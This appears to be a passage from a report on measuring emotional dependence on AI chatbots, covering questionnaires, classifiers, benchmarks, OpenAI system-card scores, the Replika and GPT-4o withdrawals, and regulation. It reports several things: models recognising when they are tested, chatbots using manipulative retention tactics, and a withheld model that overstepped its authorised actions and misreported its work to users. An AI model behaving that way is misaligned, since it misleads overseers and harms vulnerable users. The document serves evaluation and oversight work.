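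Companies that charge by the month have little financial reason to plan such endings, since a user who recovers quickly pays for fewer months. If they charged a fixed price for the whole programme, they would earn the same however long recovery took. Payment by results goes further. Hindustan Times describes a pilot by the US Center for Medicare and Medicaid Innovation, due to start in July 2026, that includes mental-health chatbots and pays set rates tied to health outcomes. But unless payments depended on doing better than a comparison group, companies could still profit by enrolling people who would have recovered anyway. Judging by how people on Therabot's waiting list improved, such recoveries could account for much of the improvement companies were paid for.

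## Measuring emotional dependence

The larger coaching trials did not measure emotional dependence. A team that wants to measure it can ask users about it, examine usage records, run classifiers on real conversations, or test how a model replies to messages that suggest the user is attached to it. Tests of the model are the easiest to run before a release, but they involve no real users.

### Questionnaires

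Researchers use questionnaires to measure loneliness, problematic use and affective dependence, which are easy to confuse. Affective dependence is an emotional need for one particular partner. The OpenAI and MIT trial measured it by adapting a scale about human relationships.

One measure of problematic use is the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, which Yu and colleagues based on earlier questionnaires about technology addiction. Its 11 statements cover topics such as preoccupation with the chatbot, lost sleep, neglected tasks, hiding use from others and turning to AI to relieve anxiety. For their year-long study, Suh and colleagues used nine of these statements and added one of their own, "I become fully absorbed when using AI conversational agents". Participants rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5, and their score was the average. The mean score was 1.62, nearly a quarter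 of participants disagreed with every statement, and nobody scored above 3.9.

Averaging can hide a serious problem. Suppose one user strongly agrees with three statements about harm, such as losing sleep, and strongly disagrees with the other seven. Another gives the neutral answer nine times and mildly agrees once. Their scores are

(3 × 5 + 7 × 1)/10 = 2.2 and (9 × 3 + 1 × 4)/10 = 3.1

The second user appears to have the bigger problem, but the first is more likely to need help.

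Suh and colleagues left out the statements about failing to cut down and about feeling anxious or irritable without access, because another questionnaire in their survey covered similar topics. This removed the item closest to "hard to reduce", which is half of the definition of dependence used here. A different scale, which PsyPost describes in an article on attachment anxiety, asks about trying and failing to cut back, so two studies of "problematic use" may be measuring somewhat different things. Suh and colleagues also warn that their scores can't be compared with any published cutoff, because they changed the answer scale and averaged the answers instead of adding them up.

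Other questionnaires focus on the relationship. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* describes the AI Attachment Scale, which Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed in five studies with 1,259 people. Its 15 items cover emotional closeness, using AI in place of human contact, and treating the AI as deserving respect or moral consideration. Replacing human contact is the most worrying of the three for dependence, because someone can feel close to a chatbot and treat it with respect without giving up contact with people.

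*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* identifies a weakness in both kinds of questionnaire. Those based on addiction can confuse emotional dependence with functional dependence, so a programmer who feels lost without a coding assistant might score highly. Those based on relationships can measure strong attachment without checking for signs of dependence. In the five-week experiment that preceded the study by Suh and colleagues, people who discussed emotional matters with a chatbot became more attached to it but reported no measurable increase in dependence. A company could present that result as alarming or reassuring by choosing which scale to publish.

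Loneliness scales are shorter and better established. Suh and colleagues used a three-question scale scored from 3 to 9. At the one-year follow-up, loneliness correlated with problematic use at 0.29, so each accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the other (0.29² ≈ 0.08). Many lonely people aren't dependent on a chatbot, and a dependent user may not feel lonely as long as the chatbot is available. A loneliness score can help show whether an app helps or harms people, but it can't identify who is dependent.

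All questionnaires also rely on people noticing a problem, admitting to it and completing the survey. In the study by Suh and colleagues, 74% of those who dropped out had a mental health condition, compared with 47% of those who stayed. The dropouts were also more impulsive. If people like them are more prone to dependence, the survey would have underestimated how common it is.

### Whether it is an addiction

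Many of these questionnaires borrow their questions from research on addiction, and psychologists disagree about whether that is justified. A widely used model of behavioural addiction has six components:

- salience, when the activity dominates someone's thoughts
- mood modification, when they use it to change how they feel
- tolerance, when they need more of it for the same effect
- withdrawal, when they feel bad without it
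- conflict with other people or other parts of life
- relapse after attempts to stop

The Reddit posts that Shen and colleagues collected fit several of these components. According to UBC, one person reported physical stress and chest pain when they weren't chatting. After the company behind Replika removed erotic role-play, users felt grief, anger and distress, which *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* likens to withdrawal. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, also argue for an addiction framework, partly because they think intensive use could contribute to psychosis in vulnerable people. Their viewpoint article draws on early clinical observations.

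Critics reply that some of the components also describe ordinary enthusiasm. Someone in the first month of a romance, for example, thinks about it constantly, feels better for it and misses the other person when apart. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) question the idea of "ChatGPT addiction" in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*. According to Suh and colleagues' summary of the criticism, intensive use should not count as a disorder without clear evidence of impaired control, distress, negative consequences and trouble functioning in daily life.

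A 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* came to a similar conclusion. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots* (Dolan, 2026) describes the review, in which a team led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo assessed 12 studies of robots and chatbots from 2010 to 2025 against strict definitions of attachment and addiction. In attachment theory, a bond counts as attachment if the person wants to stay close to the other, turns to them in distress, draws on them for the confidence to explore the world, and suffers when separated. Addiction requires loss of control, neglect of other priorities, or continued use despite harm. The team found that people had formed meaningful bonds with the machines, but that the studies did not show true attachment or a distinct addiction.

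The review shows that the evidence for chatbot addiction is weak, but it doesn't rule chatbot addiction out, because studies that didn't measure loss of control couldn't have found it. The review is also less thorough than a systematic one. The records of the original database search no longer exist, so the team had to verify its sources again, and it describes the resulting set as non-exhaustive. Two of the 12 studies were preprints. Shen and colleagues published their paper in 2026, after the period the review covers, but it probably wouldn't have changed the conclusion, because they selected posts in which people already described their use as addictive.

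The Replika case is difficult for both sides because distress at a loss is consistent with attachment, withdrawal and ordinary grief. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* suggests that there may be a problem beyond normal grief if someone repeatedly struggles to adapt to the change, and this causes lasting distress or interferes with their daily life. The editorial presents this as a hypothesis for researchers to test.

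A company doesn't have to wait for psychologists to settle whether to call the problem an addiction. The label matters for diagnosis and treatment, but a person who has tried to stop three times and is failing at work has a problem either way. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* reserves the word "dependence" for cases with impaired control or harm to someone's functioning, much like the definition used here. A questionnaire that asks directly about control and functioning is more useful than one that produces a general addiction score.

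### Usage records

Usage records don't depend on what people are willing to admit, and a company already has them for every user. Total minutes are a poor measure of dependence, but some patterns of use are better ones.

One is the share of waking time that someone spends in the app:

share = minutes in the app / minutes awake

Two hours a day is 12.5% of a 16-hour waking day. If the company estimates sleep accurately, this share can fall even as a user becomes worse off. Someone who chats for three hours and sleeps for eight spends 19% of their waking time in the app. If they keep chatting for three hours but sleep only five, the share falls to 16%. If the company instead assumes that everyone is awake for 16 hours, it will miss the lost sleep.

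A company could look for signs of emotional dependence by counting the nights each month on which a user sends messages between 1 am and 5 am local time. But a nurse on night shifts would score highly, as would someone using a coaching app for insomnia as intended. Comparing users with their own past is more informative. A user who goes from two such nights a month to 15 has changed their habits, though the cause may be something other than dependence, such as a new baby.

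Failed attempts to cut down are the closest match to the definition of emotional dependence. Some leave traces, such as when a user deletes the app and reinstalls it within a fortnight, cancels a subscription and soon restarts it, or keeps overriding a time limit they set. But people also reinstall apps when they buy a new phone, and someone who tries and fails to stop every evening may leave no trace.

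Even good usage records don't show what the app means to the user. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that similar amounts of use can reflect casual enjoyment, occasional reassurance or reliance on the app as a central way of managing emotions. In the survey by Suh and colleagues, problematic use had a correlation of 0.44 with frequency of use and 0.69 with emotional use, though overlapping questions inflate the second figure.

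A company also has data only from its own app. Someone who moves their companion from Replika to ChatGPT looks the same in Replika's data as someone who has stopped using AI companions.

### Classifiers run on real conversations

A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories, in this case conversations with and without signs of unhealthy attachment. It can detect signs that usage records miss, such as a user writing that they have stopped seeing friends because they prefer the chatbot.

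The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company wrote detailed guides defining concerning patterns, such as signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. It estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment". ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so Platformer put the number affected at 1.2 million and described them as developing a potentially unhealthy bond. Platformer's description is a little stronger than OpenAI's, which refers to possible signs in the text.

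The two percentages give a rough idea of how often these users' messages show signs of attachment. If these users sent as many messages on average as everyone else and accounted for all the flagged messages, about one in five of their messages would be flagged (0.03/0.15 = 20%). If they sent four times as many, it would be one in 20. Most of their messages would then look ordinary, and a classifier given only a few of them could easily miss the signs.

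The weekly figure doesn't show how long the attachment lasts. In a stable population of users who were active every week, 0.15% would be affected over a year if the same people showed signs each week, and up to 7.8% (52 × 0.15%) if different people did. A long-lasting attachment in a small group would call for a different response from a brief one in a much larger group.

Rarity also makes classifiers unreliable about individuals. Two numbers describe a classifier's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of dependent users it flags, and specificity is the share of other users it correctly leaves alone. Suppose 0.15% of users are dependent, and a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.5%, which would be excellent for a judgement this subtle. Among 100,000 users, it would produce these results:

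| | Dependent | Not dependent | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 135 | 499 | 634 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 99,351 | 99,366 |
| Total | 150 | 99,850 | 100,000 |

Only 135 of the 634 flagged users (21%) are dependent. The other 499 are false positives, because even a tiny error rate among the 99,850 users who are not dependent produces more false positives than there are dependent users. OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote, comparing the problem to testing for a rare disease and saying that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases.

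The 499 mistakes are a minor nuisance if the company asks flagged users how they are getting on, but a serious injustice if it restricts their accounts. A larger share of flags would also be correct where dependence is more common. In a companion app where 5% of users were dependent, the same classifier would be right about 90% of the people it flagged.

Requiring two flags before acting would help if the classifier's mistakes were random, but many of them won't be. For example, a novelist drafting a love story with ChatGPT may trigger the classifier every week for the same reason.

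False positives also distort estimates of how common dependence is. In the example, the classifier flags 0.63% of users, more than four times the true share. A company that knows its error rates can correct for this:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers above, the formula gives the correct 0.15%. But if the company believes the specificity is 99.6% when it is really 99.5%, the estimate rises to 0.26%, which overstates the number of dependent users by about three quarters. To measure specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point, experts would have to check many thousands of ordinary conversations.

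OpenAI doesn't give the error rates behind its 0.15% figure or say whether it corrected for them. It acknowledges that small differences in method can change the numbers significantly, and that later figures may not be comparable because its definitions will change, so the 0.15% is best treated as a rough indication of scale. If the figure fell to 0.10% the following year, that could be because fewer people were attached or because OpenAI had rewritten its guide.

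A definition of emotional dependence can also be too broad. If it includes nearly everyone, it can't help a company find the few who need help. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) cites a study in which 92.9% of people showed companionship-style behaviour in their chat logs, but only 11.8% said they used AI for companionship. The gap suggests that people underestimate how socially they treat chatbots.

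### Tests of model behaviour

Offline evaluations score a model's replies to messages that a dependent user might send, rather than looking for dependence in real users. For example, a test might include a message from someone who says they prefer the chatbot to real people, and mark the model down if it encourages them to rely on it alone. Companies can repeat the test on every new version before releasing it.

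The scoring depends on agreement about what a good reply looks like, and experts often disagree. OpenAI had clinicians judge replies to conversations about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance, and they agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71–77% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Two clinicians who each approved 70% of replies at random would agree on 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. On that assumption, 74% agreement, the middle of the range, is only 38% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, (74 − 58)/(100 − 58). A small difference between two models' scores could therefore depend on which clinicians wrote the marking scheme. Because the clinicians were judging replies, the figures also don't show how well they can recognise a dependent user.

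DarkBench, from 2025, is one of several public tests that cover behaviour related to dependence. It consists of 660 prompts designed to bring out six kinds of manipulative behaviour in models, and other AI models judge the replies. One of the six, user retention, includes attempts to make the user feel that the chatbot is a friend. DarkBench's overall score combines user retention with unrelated faults, such as favouring the developer's own products, so only the retention score is relevant to dependence.

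Researchers at the AI company Hugging Face released a more specific test, INTIMA, the same year. They wrote 368 prompts based on what people had posted online about their relationships with chatbots, then classified the models' replies by whether they reinforced companionship or maintained boundaries. All the models they tested reinforced companionship more often than they maintained boundaries. Reinforcement isn't necessarily harmful, since users of a companion app have asked for companionship.

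HumaneBench, also from 2025, tests whether a model still behaves well when its instructions change. It runs the same scenarios with the model's normal settings, with an instruction to put the user's wellbeing first, and with an instruction to disregard the user's wellbeing. About two thirds of the models became actively harmful when told to disregard it. This matters for companion apps because many build characters by adding their own instructions to another company's model.

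The newest tests are larger and involve more clinicians, but they focus on mental health in general. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents an open test developed with more than 80 licensed experts. Diario TI reports that the test contains 1,215 synthetic conversations, just over half of them about non-urgent matters. For each conversation, two experts independently wrote marking criteria and a third reviewed them. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, depending on its clinical importance.

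In an invented example of how such marking could work for dependence, a user writes that the chatbot is the only one who understands them. A reply might earn 5 points for acknowledging the feeling and 8 for asking about people they used to be close to, and lose 9 for agreeing that nobody else understands. A reply that acknowledges the feeling and agrees would score −4, while one that acknowledges the feeling and asks about those people would score 13.

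OpenAI generated four replies per model and had its own GPT-5.6 Sol mark them. On this test, models have improved but still struggle to ask for the right context and judge how urgent a situation is. Diario TI recommends caution because OpenAI designed the test, chose the marker and published the results. The test's mix of topics also doesn't match how often those topics come up in ChatGPT.

The mix of conversations in a benchmark can determine what its overall score means. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) analysed OpenAI's earlier HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, and identified 332 about mental health. Of these, 89 (26.8%) were about postpartum depression and three (0.9%) were about psychosis. A model could handle all three psychosis cases badly and its score would hardly change. The paper recommends reporting results separately for each area,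 and it names relational dependence as one that requires particular care.

Transluce, an independent research organisation, published the largest of these tests in August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models. Automated judges scored the conversations for 14 behaviours, which more than 30 clinical experts had helped define. To make the invented users more realistic, Transluce drew on anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people discuss mental health with their chatbots.

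In Transluce's simulated conversations, the newest models reinforced delusions or mania about 2–36% of the time, compared with 69–82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. They were also much more likely to help users connect with human support. But Transluce focused on suicidal thoughts, psychosis and mania, and a model could handle all three well and still plead with a lonely user not to log off. Its method would suit a test of dependence, because the simulated users hold whole conversations and keep the same profile for every model.

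### Whether test scores predict dependence

All of these tests score a model's replies. Few have been shown to predict which users become dependent, or even which models make users more dependent. The assumption that better replies lead to less dependence is plausible, but it could be wrong for several reasons.

In OpenAI's own example of a good reply, a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. The model answers that it is glad they enjoy talking to it, that it is there to add to what other people give them, and that "you deserve connection with others too". It then asks what makes talking to it feel easier than talking to people. A marker would reasonably give this full marks. But the reply is kind, and its closing question invites the user to confide further. The example doesn't show whether the user then rings a friend or spends another hour chatting, and that could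 easily differ from one person to the next.

The steering experiment by Kirk's team provides the best evidence that a model's manner affects users, which supports testing for such behaviour. But attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth, so simply counting signs of affection could mislead. A test that deducted a point for each sign would rank the most effusive version as the most dangerous, even though users became more attached to a milder one.

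Unlike most benchmarks, the goodbye study by De Freitas and colleagues tested how manipulative replies affect people, but only within a single session. It can't show whether someone who hears these replies every night for a year finds it harder to leave.

Checking a test would require scoring several versions of a chatbot with it, randomly assigning users to those versions, and surveying the users some months later about control and harm. If the versions with worse scores also produced more dependence, the test would have some predictive value. A test with no predictive value would still put three versions in the right order one time in six, but five versions only one time in 120.

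A test of the model alone can also miss what the rest of the app does. Two apps that use the same model could get the same score, even if one sends hourly notifications in the character's name and the other sends none.

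## What companies have tested, released and withdrawn

OpenAI has the longest public record of testing models for emotional dependence before release. Since October 2025, it has published results from its "emotional reliance" evaluation in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. These reports show what the company does when a new model scores worse than the one it replaces.

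### The first scores

The emotional reliance test gives a model difficult conversations to continue, and another AI model checks whether the replies break OpenAI's policy on unhealthy attachment. The score is the share of replies that comply, so a score of 0.95 means 5% of replies broke the policy. Most of the conversations are very long and already contain bad replies from older models, which the new model has to avoid imitating.

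OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gave the first results, comparing the August version of ChatGPT's default model with an update from 3 October. OpenAI had worked on the update with more than 170 mental health experts. In November, with its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), OpenAI made the test part of its standard safety review before a release. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) added results for GPT-5.2 in December. In the table, "Instant" models answer quickly and "Thinking" models reason at length first.

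| Model | October card | November card | December card |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 Instant (August) | 0.507 | 0.688 | – |
| GPT-5 Instant (October) | 0.976 | 0.986 | – |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | – | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | – | – | 0.938 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | – | 0.812 | – |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | – | 0.785 | 0.785 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | – | – | 0.955 |

OpenAI reported a score of 0.507 for the August model and, about two weeks later, 0.688 for the same version. It had warned that the new test might evolve, but it didn't explain the change. The increase is more than four times the drop from the October model to GPT-5.1 Instant, so readers can safely compare only scores from the same card.

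The August model was also at a disadvantage because OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly. For example, two models might each give a bad reply to 10% of hard messages, with their failures unrelated. If a company builds a test from 100 messages that the older model got wrong, the newer one will fail about 10 and score 0.90, though it is no better overall. This can't explain the whole improvement in ChatGPT, since GPT-5.1 Instant also did better than the August version in real conversations.

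### GPT-5.1 gets worse on the test

Both GPT-5.1 models scored below their predecessors. OpenAI called each drop a "slight regression". That is fair for the Thinking model, whose share of bad replies rose from 18.8% to 21.5%, but the Instant model's share nearly quadrupled, from 1.4% to 5.5%. The Instant model was meant to be more conversational than its predecessor. A warmer manner may have contributed to the drop, but OpenAI didn't identify a cause.

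OpenAI had also measured bad replies in real conversations during A/B tests. These online measurements agreed with the offline test that GPT-5.1 Instant did worse than the October model, but their statistical confidence was low. For GPT-5.1 Thinking, they disagreed with the offline test and showed an improvement, with high confidence.

Both results for the Thinking model could be right, because the offline test approximates a worst case while the online figures cover whatever people talked about. GPT-5.1 Thinking may have done better in ordinary conversations and worse in ones that had already gone wrong. That trade-off would be bad for dependent users, who are probably more likely than others to have long, intense conversations.

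Online measurements of something so rare are also imprecise. Suppose one reply in 10,000 is bad and each version sends a million replies during the test. Each version would produce about 100 bad replies, and the counts for two equally good versions would often differ by 15 or more by chance alone. The test could easily fail to detect that one version was 20% worse.

OpenAI released both models, said it was investigating their performance on emotional reliance, and promised to improve it. A month later, the share of bad replies fell from 21.5% to 4.5% with GPT-5.2 Thinking, while GPT-5.2 Instant's score fell slightly, from 0.945 to 0.938. OpenAI wrote that the GPT-5.2 models had especially improved on emotional reliance, but only the Thinking model had improved.

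### Simulated users

By early 2026 some of the older tests had become so easy that they no longer told good models apart. For its *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), OpenAI replaced the fixed conversations with simulated users who respond to what the model writes. It also began measuring the share of all the model's replies that comply with the policy, instead of judging only the last one.

Two later cards, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), used the same method.

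| Card | Emotional reliance scores, oldest model first |
| --- | --- |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.1 Instant 0.945; GPT-5.2 Instant 0.952; GPT-5.3 Instant 0.992 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.1 Thinking 0.857; GPT-5.2 Thinking 0.953; GPT-5.4 Thinking 0.985; GPT-5.5 0.915; GPT-5.6 Sol 0.953 |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant 0.987; GPT-5.5 Instant 0.965; its June update 0.989; GPT-5.6 Sol 0.961; GPT-5.6 Luna 0.965 |

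Even with a score close to 1, many conversations can contain a bad reply. If 99.2% of replies comply and a conversation has 20 of them, the chance of at least one bad reply is 1 − 0.992²⁰, or about 15%. If 94.5% comply, the chance is 68%. These figures assume bad replies are spread at random. They more likely cluster in a few conversations, which would lower both percentages but leave some users with many bad replies.

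In the July scores, the share of bad replies rose from 1.5% for GPT-5.4 Thinking to 8.5% for GPT-5.5, a large increase that the card doesn't discuss. The share then fell to 4.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A rule that compared each model only with its immediate predecessor would have approved Sol, even though Sol's share of bad replies was about three times that of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

OpenAI also described a way to test a model on more typical conversations before release. It takes past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow their data to be used to improve its models, replaces the last reply with one from the new model, and counts how many of the new replies break its policies. When OpenAI checked the method on GPT-5.5, the predicted rates were typically within a factor of 1.2 of the actual rates. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the method predicted significantly worse results on sexual content, significantly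 better results on mental health, and no other significant changes. The method avoids the artificial difficulty of the other tests, but because it replaces only one reply, it can't show how the conversation would have continued.

### The voice models

Test results are weakest for voice. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers two voice models that can listen and speak at the same time, which makes talking to them feel more natural. The larger model became the default for paying users, and the smaller, GPT-Live-1 mini, became the default for everyone else. OpenAI tested both on recordings that users had agreed to share and on prompts that it wrote from its safety policies and converted into speech.

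| Emotional reliance score | Old voice model | GPT-Live-1 | Old mini model | GPT-Live-1 mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real prompts | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Artificial prompts | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.89 |

Both new models improved a great deal on the artificial prompts, but on the real ones the larger model, GPT-Live-1, got worse and the smaller one stayed the same. Emotional reliance was the only one of six categories in which GPT-Live-1 scored below its predecessor on real prompts, and it was the lowest-scoring category for both new models.

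OpenAI says that real conversations tend to be longer and more ambiguous, that some users keep trying to push the model into unsafe replies, and that failures can be subtler and less severe. A model that does well on the artificial set has learned to handle clear-cut cases, but OpenAI warns that this may not carry over to real use. The real prompts are therefore a better guide to how a model will respond to a lonely user.

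OpenAI described the fall from 0.88 to 0.82 as not statistically significant. That doesn't make it unimportant, since the share of bad replies went from 12% to 18%, an increase of half. OpenAI doesn't state how many prompts it used. If the two models' results are treated as independent, a difference of that size becomes significant only with about 270 prompts per model:

1.96² × (0.88 × 0.12 + 0.82 × 0.18) / 0.06² ≈ 270

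In a test with 200 prompts, the same increase would probably look like noise. Testers had identified emotional reliance early on as a priority for the voice models. OpenAI reports that two further rounds of testing confirmed its fixes were robust, but the scores on real prompts give less reason for confidence.

### The August update and teenagers

In August 2026 OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's everyday models with new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna. In offline tests of emotional reliance, 3.9% of Sol's replies were bad, compared with 1.1% for the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI considered the two models largely comparable on this measure, but reported a statistically significant decline on the self-harm test, from 0.967 to 0.901. It still released the model because online tests with real users had shown no increase in bad replies about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It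 promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the offline and online results differed.

That decision is defensible if the online test was large enough to detect the problem, but OpenAI didn't publish the test's size. In March, it had also released GPT-5.3 Instant even though the model scored worse on self-harm in offline tests, again because it hadn't seen the problem in online tests. With GPT-5.1 Instant, both measures of emotional reliance had pointed to worse performance, and OpenAI still released the model.

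The August card also contained OpenAI's first separate scores for users under 18. Under the stricter standard for these users, the model shouldn't take part in romantic role-play or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. Sol scored 0.921 and Luna 0.927 on emotional reliance, compared with 0.937 for the June model. OpenAI found no statistically significant differences, but emotional reliance was the only one of the six teenage categories in which both new models scored lower than the June model.

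### GPT-6 and always-on agents

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance, both in simulated conversations and in the tests for teenagers. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which followed in September, showed no significant change from their predecessors in the simulated conversations.

Models increasingly detect when they are being tested, which makes these results less certain. OpenAI reported that in simulated coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested 8.8% of the time, compared with 2.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If models also detect simulated lonely users and behave better as a result, their scores will overstate how well they treat real users. The coding figures don't show whether this happens in emotional conversations.

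At the end of September OpenAI launched "dots", agents powered by GPT-6 Astra that run continuously and can contact users by text message, email and Slack. OpenAI tested whether dots resist malicious emails, respect changes in permissions and stay within their tasks, but didn't report a separate emotional reliance test for them. Dots are meant for practical work, but they remember users' affairs and can message them first, which are two of the features that bring people back to companion apps.

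OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes Sol as its main model for everyday work. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the system card's safety highlights, which cover cybersecurity, AI research, resistance to misuse and how well OpenAI can monitor the models, but not emotional reliance. The highlights also include the finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra.

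### Whether a bad score has stopped a release

None of the cards from October 2025 to September 2026 described here sets a pass mark for emotional reliance or reports that OpenAI delayed a model because of it. OpenAI says it runs these tests to make sure a model's behaviour meets its "safety bar", but gives no number for the bar. A model that scored 0.785 met the bar in November 2025, as did a voice model that scored 0.78 in July 2026. The tests differ, so the bar may have changed.

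OpenAI is more specific about other risks. For biology, it publishes the scores that indicate a dangerous level of capability, such as 31% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. Reaching such a score leads to stronger safeguards and doesn't necessarily block a release, but outsiders can see whether a model has reached it. OpenAI also introduced alignment tests that GPT-6 Astra had to pass before staff could use it widely.

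Thanh Niên's *OpenAI hủy công bố mô hình AI vì lo ngại an toàn*, citing the news agency AFP, reports that OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release a model called Astra 6.1, although it was better than earlier models in some respects. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in keeping to what it was authorised to do and in how it told users about the work it had done. OpenAI is evidently willing to give up a finished model when a behavioural problem seems serious enough, but it hasn't publicly treated emotional reliance as such a problem.

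There are reasons to avoid a rigid cutoff. The test changes often, its scores depend on which conversations OpenAI includes, and nobody has shown that a drop of 0.04 makes more people dependent. A rigid cutoff could also block a model for being slightly too affectionate with some users, even if it handles suicidal users much better. But without a stated limit, OpenAI can describe almost any decline as slight after seeing the result, and it has a commercial interest in doing so.

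### What other companies publish

Despite these gaps, outsiders know more about OpenAI's releases than about its competitors'. Anthropic's study of real conversations with Claude covered models already in use, and Meta's paper on its chat characters has no measure of dependence.

Google, xAI, Character.AI and Replika don't appear to publish an emotional dependence score with each release, though they may test for it privately. The gap matters most for Character.AI and Replika, because they sell relationships with characters and their users are more likely to become attached than people who use a chatbot for practical tasks. Outside researchers can test their chatbots' replies, as the goodbye study did, but only after release and without access to the previous version.

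### Replika in February 2023

Too much attachment is harder for a company to fix after release, because changing the chatbot can hurt the people who are attached to it. Luka, the maker of Replika, faced this problem in February 2023, when Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. That month, Luka removed erotic role-play for users worldwide.

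Users found that companions they had talked to for months or years now deflected any sexual or romantic advance. Many said the character's personality had changed, and some described the loss as a bereavement or a rejection by a partner. Moderators of the main Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention services. The role-play had been part of what some users valued most, including some who were disabled, widowed or in unhappy marriages.

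In late March, Luka let users who had joined before February return to the earlier version. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, said the only way to make up for their loss was to give them their partners back as they had been. New users didn't get the option. This policy limited further distress among existing users and stopped more people from forming the same kind of attachment, at least for a time. It also returned the most attached users to the product that had worried the regulator.

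The reaction can't show how many users were dependent. Some of the anger was about money, since people had paid for a year's subscription and then lost a feature they had bought it for.

### GPT-4o, removed twice

OpenAI had a similar experience in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Some users complained about disrupted work. Others saw GPT-4o as a friend or partner, and one told Altman in a public question session that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". People credited the old model with helping them through illness, grief and loneliness. Within days Altman restored it for paying subscribers. He admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people, and promised plenty of notice if the company ever withdrew it again.

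OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o for the second time on 13 February 2026. It had announced the withdrawal on 29 January, giving users 15 days' notice. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day and that it had built some of the warmth people missed into newer models. By then, several families had sued OpenAI, alleging that conversations with GPT-4o had contributed to suicides.

The 0.1% figure understates how many people wanted the model, because free users couldn't choose it and subscribers had to select it. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so even 0.1% was probably hundreds of thousands of people. Some campaigned to keep the model, and others tried to recreate their companion by giving a newer model their old conversations and instructions.

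Users' accounts of benefit and their grief at losing GPT-4o cannot settle whether it was good for them. OpenAI could have tested this by withdrawing the model from randomly chosen groups of users at different times over several months, and asking all of them about loneliness, sleep and contact with friends during that time. Most users would also have had more than 15 days to prepare.

The emotional reliance scores in OpenAI's system cards start with GPT-5 and include no figure for GPT-4o, so nobody can use them to check whether the test would have flagged the model that people found hardest to give up.

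## What laws and regulators require

No law in California, New York, China or the European Union sets a level of emotional dependence that would stop a company from releasing a chatbot. California comes closest, because from July 2027 companies there must assess the risks to children before they release a new companion chatbot, but the assessment has no pass mark. Most of the other rules require companies to tell users they are talking to a machine, respond to talk of suicide, or keep certain chatbot behaviour away from minors.

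| Law | Main duties | Whom it protects | Start date | Enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 243 | Disclosure, crisis protocol, break reminders for known minors | All users | 1 January 2026 | Lawsuits by injured users, for at least $1,000 per violation |
| California SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | Risk assessments, time limits, limits on chatbot behaviour, audits | Under-18s | 1 January 2027, but most duties from 1 July 2027 | Up to $5,000 per child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one; lawsuits by harmed children |
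| New York Article 47 | Disclosure, crisis protocol | All users | 5 November 2025 | State attorney general; up to $15,000 a day |
| New York Article 48 | Age checks, ban on "unsafe" features | Under-18s | 1 January 2027 | State attorney general; up to $25,000 per violation |
| China's interim measures | Safety assessments, crisis intervention, limits on excessive use | All users, with extra duties for minors and the elderly | 15 July 2026 | Cyberspace Administration of China and other regulators |
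| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Ban on harmful manipulation | Everyone | 2 February 2025 | National authorities; up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

### Disclosure, reminders and crisis protocols

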